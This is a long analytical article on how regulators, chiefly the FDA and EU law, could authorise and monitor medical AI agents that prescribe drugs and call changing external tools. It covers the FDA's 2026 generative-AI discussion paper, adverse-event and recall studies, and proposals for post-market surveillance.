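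Utah has allowed more autonomy. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The pilot excluded some drugs, including those for pain and ADHD. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handled that class alone.

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, which still allows up to 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. A more important problem for agents is that the trial design concentrates supervision at the beginning, while a vendor may revise an interaction database at any time. Utah's permission also doesn't settle whether the software needs FDA authorisation, because a state cannot waive federal device law.

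### What a few cases can establish

UpDoc's clearance shows that US device law allows software that converses freely with patients and adjusts their medication. It does not show how the FDA would treat an agent that chooses its own tools. No such agent is among the cleared devices, but this does not prove that the FDA would refuse one. Manufacturers design products that they expect to pass, and the FDA does not publish the 510(k) applications it turns down, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether companies have tried and failed to get a freer agent cleared or have not tried.

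ADVOCATE may not answer the question either. If the agents from Atman and UpDoc succeed, their success will be evidence for rules engines with a conversational interface. A better test would be to give the same cases to two versions of one agent, one with a fixed order of checks and one that chooses its own order, and alter a tool halfway through. Kaiser Permanente could do this in shadow mode without risk to patients, but ARPA-H has not announced any such comparison.

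## The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI devices and the replies to it

On 18 August 2026, eight months after clearing UpDoc, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about such a device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. This could suit agents, because no test before sale can cover a tool that its vendor changes later. However, some failures would be discovered only once the agent is treating patients.

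### The status of the paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy changes and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing processes, but the controls after sale may need new powers. If the FDA authorised devices on less evidence and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would bear the extra risk without the protection meant to justify it.

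The FDA's discussion paper has 30 pages and 26 numbered questions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics helps companies prepare FDA submissions and had urged the agency to rely more on monitoring, so its enthusiasm calls for some caution. Several law firms describe the main proposals the same way.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's definition of generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce new content, such as text or images. The FDA stresses that it regulates medical devices, not generative AI itself. A chatbot that handles a clinic's appointments could therefore fall outside the agency's remit even if it used the same model as the heart-failure agent.

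### The two-axis risk grid

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis describes how independently the function acts, and the consequences axis describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell lists four positions that different versions of the heart-failure agent could occupy on the activity axis.

| Position on the activity axis | Version of the heart-failure agent |
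|---|---|
| Information that does not direct action | Estimates the patient's risk of going into hospital |
| Information that directs action | Tells the patient to take 50 mg of spironolactone |
| Action under a professional's supervision | Prepares an order that a cardiologist must approve |
| Fully autonomous action | Sends the prescription itself |

Software that acts autonomously is not necessarily in the highest risk category. In one of the FDA's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only provides information also varies in risk. The agency rates advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low-risk but advice about adjusting long-acting insulin as high-risk.

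The rating can be higher when the users are patients rather than doctors, or generalists rather than specialists, because they may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. It can also rise when a conversation begins with general information and gradually turns into instructions, so the FDA would judge the whole exchange. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The agency is also considering rating measurement functions higher on the consequences axis when users cannot check the results. The same reasoning could apply to the dose calculator inside an autonomous agent, because nobody sees the result before the agent acts on it.

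The grid does not determine whether software is a device, which risk class it belongs to or how much evidence it needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies all three as open questions. For example, the FDA cleared UpDoc without clinical studies but now uses insulin adjustment as an example of high-risk information.

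Neither axis measures how easily a device's behaviour can change, which is a more serious limitation for agents. A heart-failure agent with four fixed tools and one that can search an open registry would have the same position on the grid if both prescribed spironolactone without approval. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. In this comparison, greater autonomy raises the probability of harm because fewer people can catch a mistake. But the probability also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, and an unfamiliar tool could make them more frequent. The FDA could account for this by rating open access to tools as a separate risk factor.

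### Testing the device as deployed

Before sale, the FDA would combine non-clinical tests, or "benchmarking", with "clinical confirmation". The manufacturer would have to test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", and could not rely on a supplier's results for the foundation model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that instructions, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all affect performance. The experiments on agents strongly support this requirement, since adding retrieved documents made some models less safe and reordering a tool list changed which tool a model called.

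Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. Three concern safety, such as recognising emergencies and staying within the device's scope. Four concern clinical skill, including dosing by kidney function and noticing implausible values. Two concern whether performance holds up across patient groups, repeated runs and different wordings. The tenth, element A.1, applies only to agents and covers whether they plan within safe limits, recognise tool errors and stop for human approval before irreversible actions.

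To test the heart-failure agent on tool errors, an engineer could make the dose calculator time out, return 500 mg instead of 50 mg, or return a result for another patient. A good agent should notice each of these faults. It would have much more trouble noticing if the interaction checker reported no interactions because the vendor had deleted the entry for spironolactone and trimethoprim. That reply is identical to the correct reply for two drugs that are safe together, so the agent could detect the error only if it already knew about the interaction or consulted a second source. An agent could therefore do well on A.1 and still miss the database change that worries regulators most.

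The requirement for human approval also needs interpretation. If every prescription counts as irreversible, an agent that passes A.1 can never prescribe autonomously, although the FDA includes autonomous prescribing on its grid. A narrower reading would require approval only for actions that nobody could undo in time, such as ordering an injection that a nurse will give within minutes.

The FDA is interested in published, reusable tests that would let reviewers compare products. It recognises that public tests can leak into a model's training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients, and it asks whether independent bodies could keep secret test sets. Agents are harder to compare because their tools differ. Giving every agent the same simulated calculator makes the scores comparable, but they do not measure the devices as deployed. Each agent could instead be tested with its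 own calculator, as in the real product, but a low score may then be due to a bad calculator or a model that misused a good one. A manufacturer could run both versions and see where the results differ.

The FDA would want manufacturers to fix their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if the grader is itself a language model. Lenz objects that the paper does not discuss how to write the design requirements from which the pass marks should come. That is a substantial omission for agents, because a requirement such as "chooses suitable tools" is harder to turn into a pass mark than "calls the interaction checker before every order".

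### Clinical confirmation

Good scores on non-clinical tests may not carry over to real clinics, so the FDA would add one or more of five kinds of clinical evidence. In order of increasing rigour, they are:

- tests on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", the method Kaiser Permanente will use first in the ADVOCATE programme
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' assessments of the device's work on real cases
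- prospective studies, including randomised trials

The agency would not require a prospective study for every device. That may be reasonable for software that answers single questions, but the alternatives are less suited to agents that treat patients over months. In shadow deployment, the heart-failure agent might recommend raising spironolactone to 50 mg in March while the doctor keeps the patient on 25 mg. April's potassium result then reflects the doctor's decision, so researchers cannot see how the agent would have responded to the effects of its own. Past records have the same limitation. A simulated patient whose potassium responds to each dose could fill part of the gap, but only a prospective study can show how the agent's decisions affect real patients.

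The FDA also asks what the device's performance should be compared with. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. Wilson Sonsini adds that the agency is considering comparisons with the care patients would otherwise receive, which may be delayed or absent. Whether an agent passes could depend on which comparison is used. An agent that adjusts heart-failure drugs slightly less well than a cardiologist may still help a patient who would otherwise wait three months to see one. But a benefit measured against delayed care would not justify using the agent in a hospital where a cardiologist is available the same day.

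### The analogy with licensing clinicians

The FDA modelled this approach on the assessment of doctors, who pass examinations, practise under supervision and are reassessed later, but are not tested on every case they might meet. The agency reasons that a device with open-ended inputs needs a similar approach. According to Innolitics, the paper cites academic work including an article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025) and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026).

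The analogy suggests a way to assess a device without testing every possible sequence of tool calls, of which there are 4,096 with just four tools and six calls. An examiner can sample a doctor's work and draw conclusions about the rest because the abilities behind different tasks overlap. A doctor who understands why spironolactone raises potassium will probably be careful with other drugs that do the same.

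Critics can object that an agent is less predictable than a member of staff, so a sample reveals less about it. A competent pharmacist would not stop using a familiar calculator because someone relabelled a box, as models did in the experiments on tool choice. An agent may therefore pass a difficult examination and fail at something no examiner would think to test.

Unlike a doctor, who is still the same person months after passing an examination, an agent can also change overnight if its supplier replaces the foundation model. An agent's error about a drug can affect every hospital that uses the agent, whereas the same error by a doctor harms only that doctor's patients.

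Doctors also treat similar patients differently, though, and no hospital can make them repeat 300 cases every night or replay their reasoning step by step. Manufacturers can do both with an agent if they have kept the relevant versions and records. Agents need frequent reassessment more than doctors do, and it is also much more practical for them.

Hospitals usually require surgeons who already hold a medical licence to demonstrate competence with a surgical robot before operating with it. If the FDA followed this part of the analogy, an agent that had passed a general test would still need a separate test for each important new tool.

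### Less certainty before sale

The FDA's most important question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring. Manufacturers could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real cases. Manufacturers could also watch for drift caused by changes in patients, data or components. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this work and, if so, how to evaluate them.

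Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. It describes a study before sale as a snapshot of one version of the device in one group of patients, and a small company must pay for that study before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the device changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

The case for the exchange depends on which uncertainty the FDA would be accepting. A longer study before sale would do little to reduce uncertainty about later database revisions. But a manufacturer can use simulated runs to measure fairly cheaply, before sale, how often the heart-failure agent omits the interaction check with its present tools. The FDA would have much less reason to let the manufacturer postpone that measurement until patients are using the product.

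The value of accepting a smaller test in exchange for monitoring depends heavily on what the monitoring looks for. An agent with a perfect score on 300 test cases could still have an omission rate of up to about 1%. With 3,000 cases, that limit would fall to about 0.1%. Suppose the FDA accepts the smaller test, the true rate is 1%, and 100 of the agent's 2,000 monthly reviews involve a dangerous interaction. The agent will then miss about one a month. Clinicians who read a random 5% of the reviews have a 5% chance of seeing each miss, and a 54% chance of seeing none of the year's 12 (0.95¹²). An automatic search for orders without an interaction check would find all 12 if the logs were complete.

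Lenz doubts that the FDA would go through with it. The agency has said, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, that data collected after sale could settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also points out that quality system rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, whereas a generative AI device can drift without any distinct change. The exchange rests on the assumption that surveillance can detect the failures that premarket testing misses.

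### Changes made by suppliers

The FDA asks which changes manufacturers should only have to document in their own quality systems and which should need its authorisation first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes these as the two ends of a range, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one option for changes manufacturers can anticipate.

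The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate updates that a supplier makes to its foundation model, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In 2024 Innolitics proposed running the same performance test every night to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model. For the heart-failure agent, such a test could also detect some revisions to the interaction database, but only those that affected drugs in the test cases.

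The FDA should therefore extend its interest in suppliers to tool vendors. It asks whether devices need extra evaluation or oversight when they use external tools, act autonomously over several steps, or leave fewer opportunities for human review. According to Covington, the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and notes that some may not be devices. The paper sets no policy, so it also doesn't settle whether an agent changes the device when it selects a different tool.

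The FDA suggests a voluntary scheme of master files for foundation models, which could help manufacturers that know little about the model they have bought. With the supplier's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the supplier's confidential file in its submission. Innolitics reports that the file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove its own device safe and effective.

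The commitment to give notice would probably be the most useful part for an agent's manufacturer, who could then test before the agent's behaviour changed. But suppliers may not want to make that commitment. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary system work. Medical devices are a small part of the market for a general model, so a supplier could easily decide that the extra duties were not worth the trouble. Master files might be more practical for tool vendors whose main business is medicine, such as the vendor of a drug-interaction database.

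### What the replies asked for

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 after drawing more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health-care providers and device companies commented. Respondents chose whether to comment, so the number of comments on one side doesn't measure public or professional support. A patient writing alone and an association representing thousands of hospitals each count as one comment.

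The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the most detailed business response, draws on the views of device manufacturers, foundation model suppliers and health systems. The Chamber supports the two-axis grid as a guide to managing risk and planning evidence, but doesn't want the FDA to turn it into a new system of risk classes. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two manufacturers might place similar products differently on the grid.

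The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. The heart-failure agent's manufacturer, for example, could easily add an approval button and describe the product as supervised, even if a busy doctor pressed the button for every order without reading it. The Chamber wants the rating to reflect whether a qualified person actually reviews an output before it affects care, which would help prevent this. It also opposes treating products as riskier merely because patients use them, and contrasts software that prepares someone for a future appointment with software that recommends an immediate change in medication.

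The Chamber rejects broad claims of "competency" and prefers to measure performance on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs a doctor. The FDA also wants to test each device for its intended use, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. But the Chamber is right that the word "competency" could mislead. A hospital that hears an agent is "competent" in heart failure might assume that it will still be competent after someone connects another tool.

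Groups representing health-care providers mainly asked the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong when a model supplier or database vendor makes the change, because a manufacturer can negotiate for notice and run tests, whereas a doctor usually cannot. It is weaker when a hospital adds its own interaction checker or its laboratory adopts a new formula for kidney function, because the manufacturer may not know about the change. The hospital would then need at least a duty to report it.

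The American Medical Association also favours oversight in proportion to risk. Its statement, *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, presents this as a way to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. The American Hospital Association (2025) took part in an earlier FDA consultation and sent recommendations on generative AI devices on the day the 2026 consultation closed.

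That earlier consultation, in late 2025, covered the monitoring of AI devices in use and drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting. Device companies asked the FDA to use its existing frameworks and not add requirements. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the trade association AdvaMed had taken a similar position on generative AI in January 2025, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its review pathways.

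Under the proposed exchange, companies would gain from lighter testing before sale, but these older positions show that many have resisted new duties afterwards. If the FDA reduced the testing and left the new duties voluntary, a manufacturer that monitored its agent carefully would have higher costs than a competitor that did not. The agency could avoid this by making specific monitoring a condition of authorisation, as Paulsen suggested for De Novo devices.

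### When guidance might follow

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper is meant to "inform the development of future guidance". Taylor reported that the FDA has also made AI guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). Neither statement commits the agency to publishing rules for agents by a particular date.

Covington expects formal policy on generative AI to take from several months to several years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on PCCPs in April 2019 and its final guidance in December 2024. At that pace, final guidance on generative AI would arrive in about April 2032. However, the agency had authorised its first PCCPs by 2020, well before Congress gave them a statutory basis.

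Individual decisions may set the first standards for agents in the same way. The teams in ARPA-H's heart-failure programme must submit their products to the FDA by about autumn 2028. Reviewers may then have to decide, while the general policy is still under discussion, how much evidence to require before sale and which supplier changes manufacturers may handle themselves.

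## What incident reports, recalls and surveys show about devices in use

Accepting more uncertainty before sale, as the FDA has proposed, only makes sense if monitoring finds the failures that earlier testing missed. Researchers have examined adverse-event reports and recalls for the roughly 900 AI devices the agency had authorised by August 2024. The records are incomplete, and a handful of products account for most of the reports. None of the studies identifies a device that chooses its own tools, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents.

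### Who has to report what

All three regimes require companies to report serious events, but the triggers and deadlines differ. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the US rule, and *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) summarises the MDR rule. The European Commission's *Article 73* page has the current text of the AI Act.

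| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Manufacturers, importers, and hospitals and other "user facilities" | For manufacturers: a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
| MDR, Articles 87 and 88 | Manufacturer | A serious incident, a corrective action taken for safety, or a trend in less serious incidents | For serious incidents: 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
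| AI Act, Article 73: general rule | Provider | A serious incident that the AI system caused or probably caused | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 73: medical devices | Provider | Only a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

The last row greatly narrows the AI Act's role in medicine. If the heart-failure agent orders a dangerous dose and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the MDR alone. It would have to report under the AI Act if, for example, the agent gave women lower doses for no medical reason and so breached equality law. Taylor Wessing (2025) found the same division in the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft also requires a report when the causal link between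 the AI system and the harm is only indirect, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. This broad reading changes little for medical devices, because manufacturers report harm to health under the MDR.

Manufacturers of medical devices probably have nothing to report under Article 73 of the AI Act before August 2028. The amended *Article 113* postpones parts of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk does not apply until August 2028. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* also gives 2028 as the start of the monitoring duties for medical AI.

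EU law also requires manufacturers to look for problems before anyone complains. Under Article 83 of the MDR they must systematically collect information on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. This includes clinical follow-up, the gathering of clinical data from real use to confirm that the device is safe and to find unknown risks. Article 72 of the AI Act adds a monitoring system designed for AI, and the limit on reports about medical devices does not affect it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, which reproduces a non-binding explanation in the Act, this monitoring should, where relevant, cover interaction with other AI systems, devices and software. An interaction database fits that description well. But if lawmakers move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, Article 72 will not apply to them directly.

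It is unclear whether a skipped interaction check is a reportable event when nobody is hurt. The FDA treats a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. If the manufacturer specified that the agent would call the checker in at least 99% of relevant cases, one omission in 100 meets the specification, even though it could kill someone. Babic and colleagues give a similar example. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that case alone doesn't show whether the device malfunctioned. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong, but no report about a single patient would reveal it. The MDR's duty to report trends suits such failures better, provided the manufacturer notices the individual incidents.

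### What the adverse-event reports contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, for reports on 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them (63%). A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microorganisms had 319, and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor had 275.

They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type does not support the 98% figure. The four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, so four devices cannot account for more than that. The reports are highly concentrated either way, but it is doubtful that they are more concentrated than those for devices without AI.

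The bioMérieux reports are the most relevant to agents. Most concern misidentified microorganisms, and many of the errors seem to come from limits in the system's knowledge base, a library of known profiles that it compares with each test result. The largest group of reports about AI devices therefore seems to be partly about reference data, which the heart-failure agent also gets from its interaction database. Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the errors were or whether the AI was responsible.

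Many reports lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's counts give 65%, not 73%, for the second row.) Manufacturers often cannot fill the gaps later. DarioHealth recorded in one report that the user had refused to go through the problem with its staff, and in another that the user never replied.

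The category of an event can also mislead, because a report of a death or injury does not necessarily mean that the device caused it. Of the 943 reports, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. HeartFlow reported an injury after its software, which analyses blood flow to the heart, missed a patient's disease, but it then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

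The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a device is, because nobody records how often people use it. DarioHealth may have many reports because it has many users or because it reports conscientiously. WAVE, a hospital monitoring platform, had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, a failure that could kill a patient if it happened again.

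Other studies of the same database also found few reports. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports on devices with machine learning and found that 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses, as cited in *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). Near misses are probably much more common than that, since people have less reason to report an event that hurt nobody.

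Reviewing a planned sample of cases can reveal far more, including the rate of harmful advice, which MAUDE cannot provide. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe research by Agweyu and colleagues on a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians kept 48 of these out of the final record, but the other 67 stayed in. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the system. That result is only partly reassuring for the heart-failure agent, because no clinician would be there to catch its mistakes before they affected the patient.

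### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing. In the United States, the term covers corrections such as software fixes as well as removals from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%), counting a recall once for each device it covered. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. More than half (108) were still unresolved when the study ended.

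Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Public companies' products may also be more widely used, which would give more people the chance to find a fault. The study did not adjust for how much hospitals used each device.

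Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave, and one of their five categories was changes made after sale. The other four categories account for 180 of the 182 recalls, so at most two were attributed to such changes. This count could miss harmful changes, because if a vendor's revision made a device give wrong results, the manufacturer would probably describe the cause as a diagnostic error, the largest category with 109 recalls. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Updates are common, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study by Li, Guo and colleagues in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received a new software version. The recall records therefore cannot show what most updates did.

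In the most recent study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

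The researchers found neither a US report nor a European notice for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. Some reports may exist under names that the search did not match, and manufacturers can discover faults through their own testing. Even so, a regulator who relied on these two sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

Ren and colleagues also examined which kinds of problem were associated with recalls. Usage problems, where people did not use the device as its manufacturer expected, were associated with roughly three times the estimated risk of a recall, as were reports with too little information to classify. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the plausible range for usage problems runs from no effect to almost 11 times the risk. It is also unclear what causes what, because a European safety notice often announces the same corrective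 action that the FDA lists as a recall. Still, the link with missing information suggests that an uninformative report is not a sign of a minor problem.

### What hospitals are in a position to notice

People can report a device event only if they suspect the device was involved. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists the usual obstacles to reporting: staff don't connect the event with a device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports such events.

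Knowledge of the rules is poor even among doctors who use AI regularly. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by Cuocolo and colleagues, only 29% of those using AI devices considered themselves familiar with the MDR and its surveillance rules, compared with 10% of non-users. Radiology is probably one of the better-informed specialties, since it adopted AI early. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 48% of the 572 radiologists in a separate 2024 survey used AI. These surveys measure awareness and use, not whether a hospital has the staff and data to test a device itself.

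Early adopters describe monitoring as improvised. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) are studying hospitals that use AI devices under FDA rules, and in *Who moved my scan?* they write that physicians end up as the "AI's QA testers". Physicians work out for themselves where a tool is good enough and where its factory settings produce too many alerts, and then use it selectively. The article is an opinion piece, so it can't show how common this is. If it is common, it would help explain why reports are so scarce, since a doctor who has learned to work around a tool's weak spots has little reason to tell the manufacturer about them. Babic and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find useless and quietly stop consulting.

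A doctor can test a tool this way only if the doctor sees its output. A cardiologist using the advising version of the heart-failure agent might notice after a few weeks that it overlooks antibiotics. If the agent prescribes instead, the first person to notice might be a pharmacist, an emergency doctor or the patient, none of whom would see how it reached its decision.

Professional bodies have started to say who should do the monitoring. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to put one named person in charge, with help from clinicians, medical physicists and IT staff, and to report regularly to the clinical director. Cuocolo and colleagues sought agreement among 14 experts from the European Society of Radiology, and 12 of 13 proposed statements reached the required 75% support. Three of them are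 especially relevant to agents:

- Hospitals should collect performance data as institutions and not rely on individual doctors to volunteer it.
- When a manufacturer adds a function, it should update the surveillance system at the same time.
- Manufacturers should review the data and present it to users periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months.

The second recommendation would cover a new dose calculator, but not a vendor's revision of existing data, because it adds no function. Under the third, a database updated weekly would have 26 to 52 releases between reviews. The experts had imaging software in mind, and their agreement is professional judgement, not evidence that the measures work. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) also lacks such evidence for its monitoring templates, which it presents as concepts that nobody has yet validated.

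### Gaps that matter for agents

Some weaknesses in the surveillance of existing AI devices are well documented. Their consequences for agents are mostly inferred, because hardly any medical agents are in use.

| Subject | Documented | Inferred for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of reports | Reports often lack the date, place and reporter | They have no set place for the tool called or its version |
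| Duty to report | It falls on companies and hospitals dealing with a regulated device | A tool vendor outside device law may owe no report |
| Omissions | Staff often fail to link harm with a device | A skipped check can look like ordinary care |
| Repeatability | Agents vary between runs on identical inputs | Investigators may be unable to reproduce a fault |
| Frequency | Nobody records how often people use a device | A fall in how often an agent makes a check would not appear |
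| Shared causes | Most widely used agents rely on a few model families | One supplier's fault could produce reports that seem unrelated |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that every report record the product's version, its input and output, how the user responded and, where possible, how often people use the product. This would help, but the heart-failure agent's version number would stay the same while the vendor revised the interaction database every week. The present problem codes would also scatter the evidence. The international scheme that Ren and colleagues used has 27 main categories, and four clinics could reasonably report the same deleted warning under output, software, compatibility and usage. Reporters can name the tool in the free text, which current language models could search quickly, but a search can't recover a version number that the reporter left out.

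The database vendor might be the first to learn of a fault, because many customers use its data. If its product is exempt from US device law, as a standalone interaction checker is, the vendor is not a device manufacturer and appears to have no duty to tell the FDA. The agent's manufacturer would depend on its contract with the vendor to hear of the fault. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of AI devices report to the FDA every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or changed the conditions of use. A similar report on tools would cover about 13 weekly releases, but the manufacturer could include only those it knew about.

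Omissions are probably the most serious gap. If the agent fails to check for interactions and a patient's potassium rises, emergency staff will see a known side effect of taking spironolactone with trimethoprim, a combination doctors also sometimes prescribe by mistake. If the agent never proposes a higher dose that the patient needs, the patient's decline will look like the natural course of heart failure.

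A hypothetical example shows how few of an agent's misses could be reported. Suppose the agent misses 12 dangerous interactions a year at one clinic, one miss in ten puts a patient in hospital, and staff connect one in ten of those admissions with the agent. The clinic would then file a report about once every eight years (12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12 a year). Fifty such clinics would together have 600 misses a year but file only about six reports, each describing a single patient, and the other 594 or so misses would go unreported.

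An investigator may be unable to reproduce a reported failure. Suppose the agent omits the check in 1% of runs on a case like the patient's. An investigator who repeated the case 50 times would have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no omission, and might conclude that the agent was working properly. The original trajectory would show whether the agent omitted the check, but it may no longer exist. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a patient's harm may be discovered after that. Article 73 also forbids a provider under investigation to alter the AI system in a way that could obscure the cause without first informing the authorities. A database vendor unaware of the investigation could make such a change in its next weekly release.

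If medical agents rely on the same few model families as the products in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, a faulty model update could cause errors in devices from several companies. Each company would file reports under its own product's name, and no single manufacturer could see the shared problem. A regulator could not trace the affected devices with the index, which does not cover specialised products. Outside researchers cannot always trace them from public records either. UpDoc's public record, for example, does not include the name of its language model.

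## Methods for monitoring an agent whose tools change

Incident reports will rarely show that a change in a tool has altered an agent, so the manufacturer has to look for such effects itself. Researchers have proposed saving dated snapshots of the agent's parts, replaying recorded runs, repeating tests on fixed cases, setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and enforcing permissions outside the model. Some hospitals and companies already use some of these methods, but there is little evidence of how well they work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that the best evidence on monitoring clinical AI in use came from a few studies, mostly in high-income countries and weighted towards radiology.

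### Snapshots and test calls

Nannini and colleagues propose that a provider save the agent's tool catalogue, memory and binding rules at set intervals. For the heart-failure agent, a program could save the four tool listings every night and compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one character of the listing changes. It would compare each hash with the one on file from the assessment, so the manufacturer would know by morning if a vendor had renamed an input field in the dose calculator.

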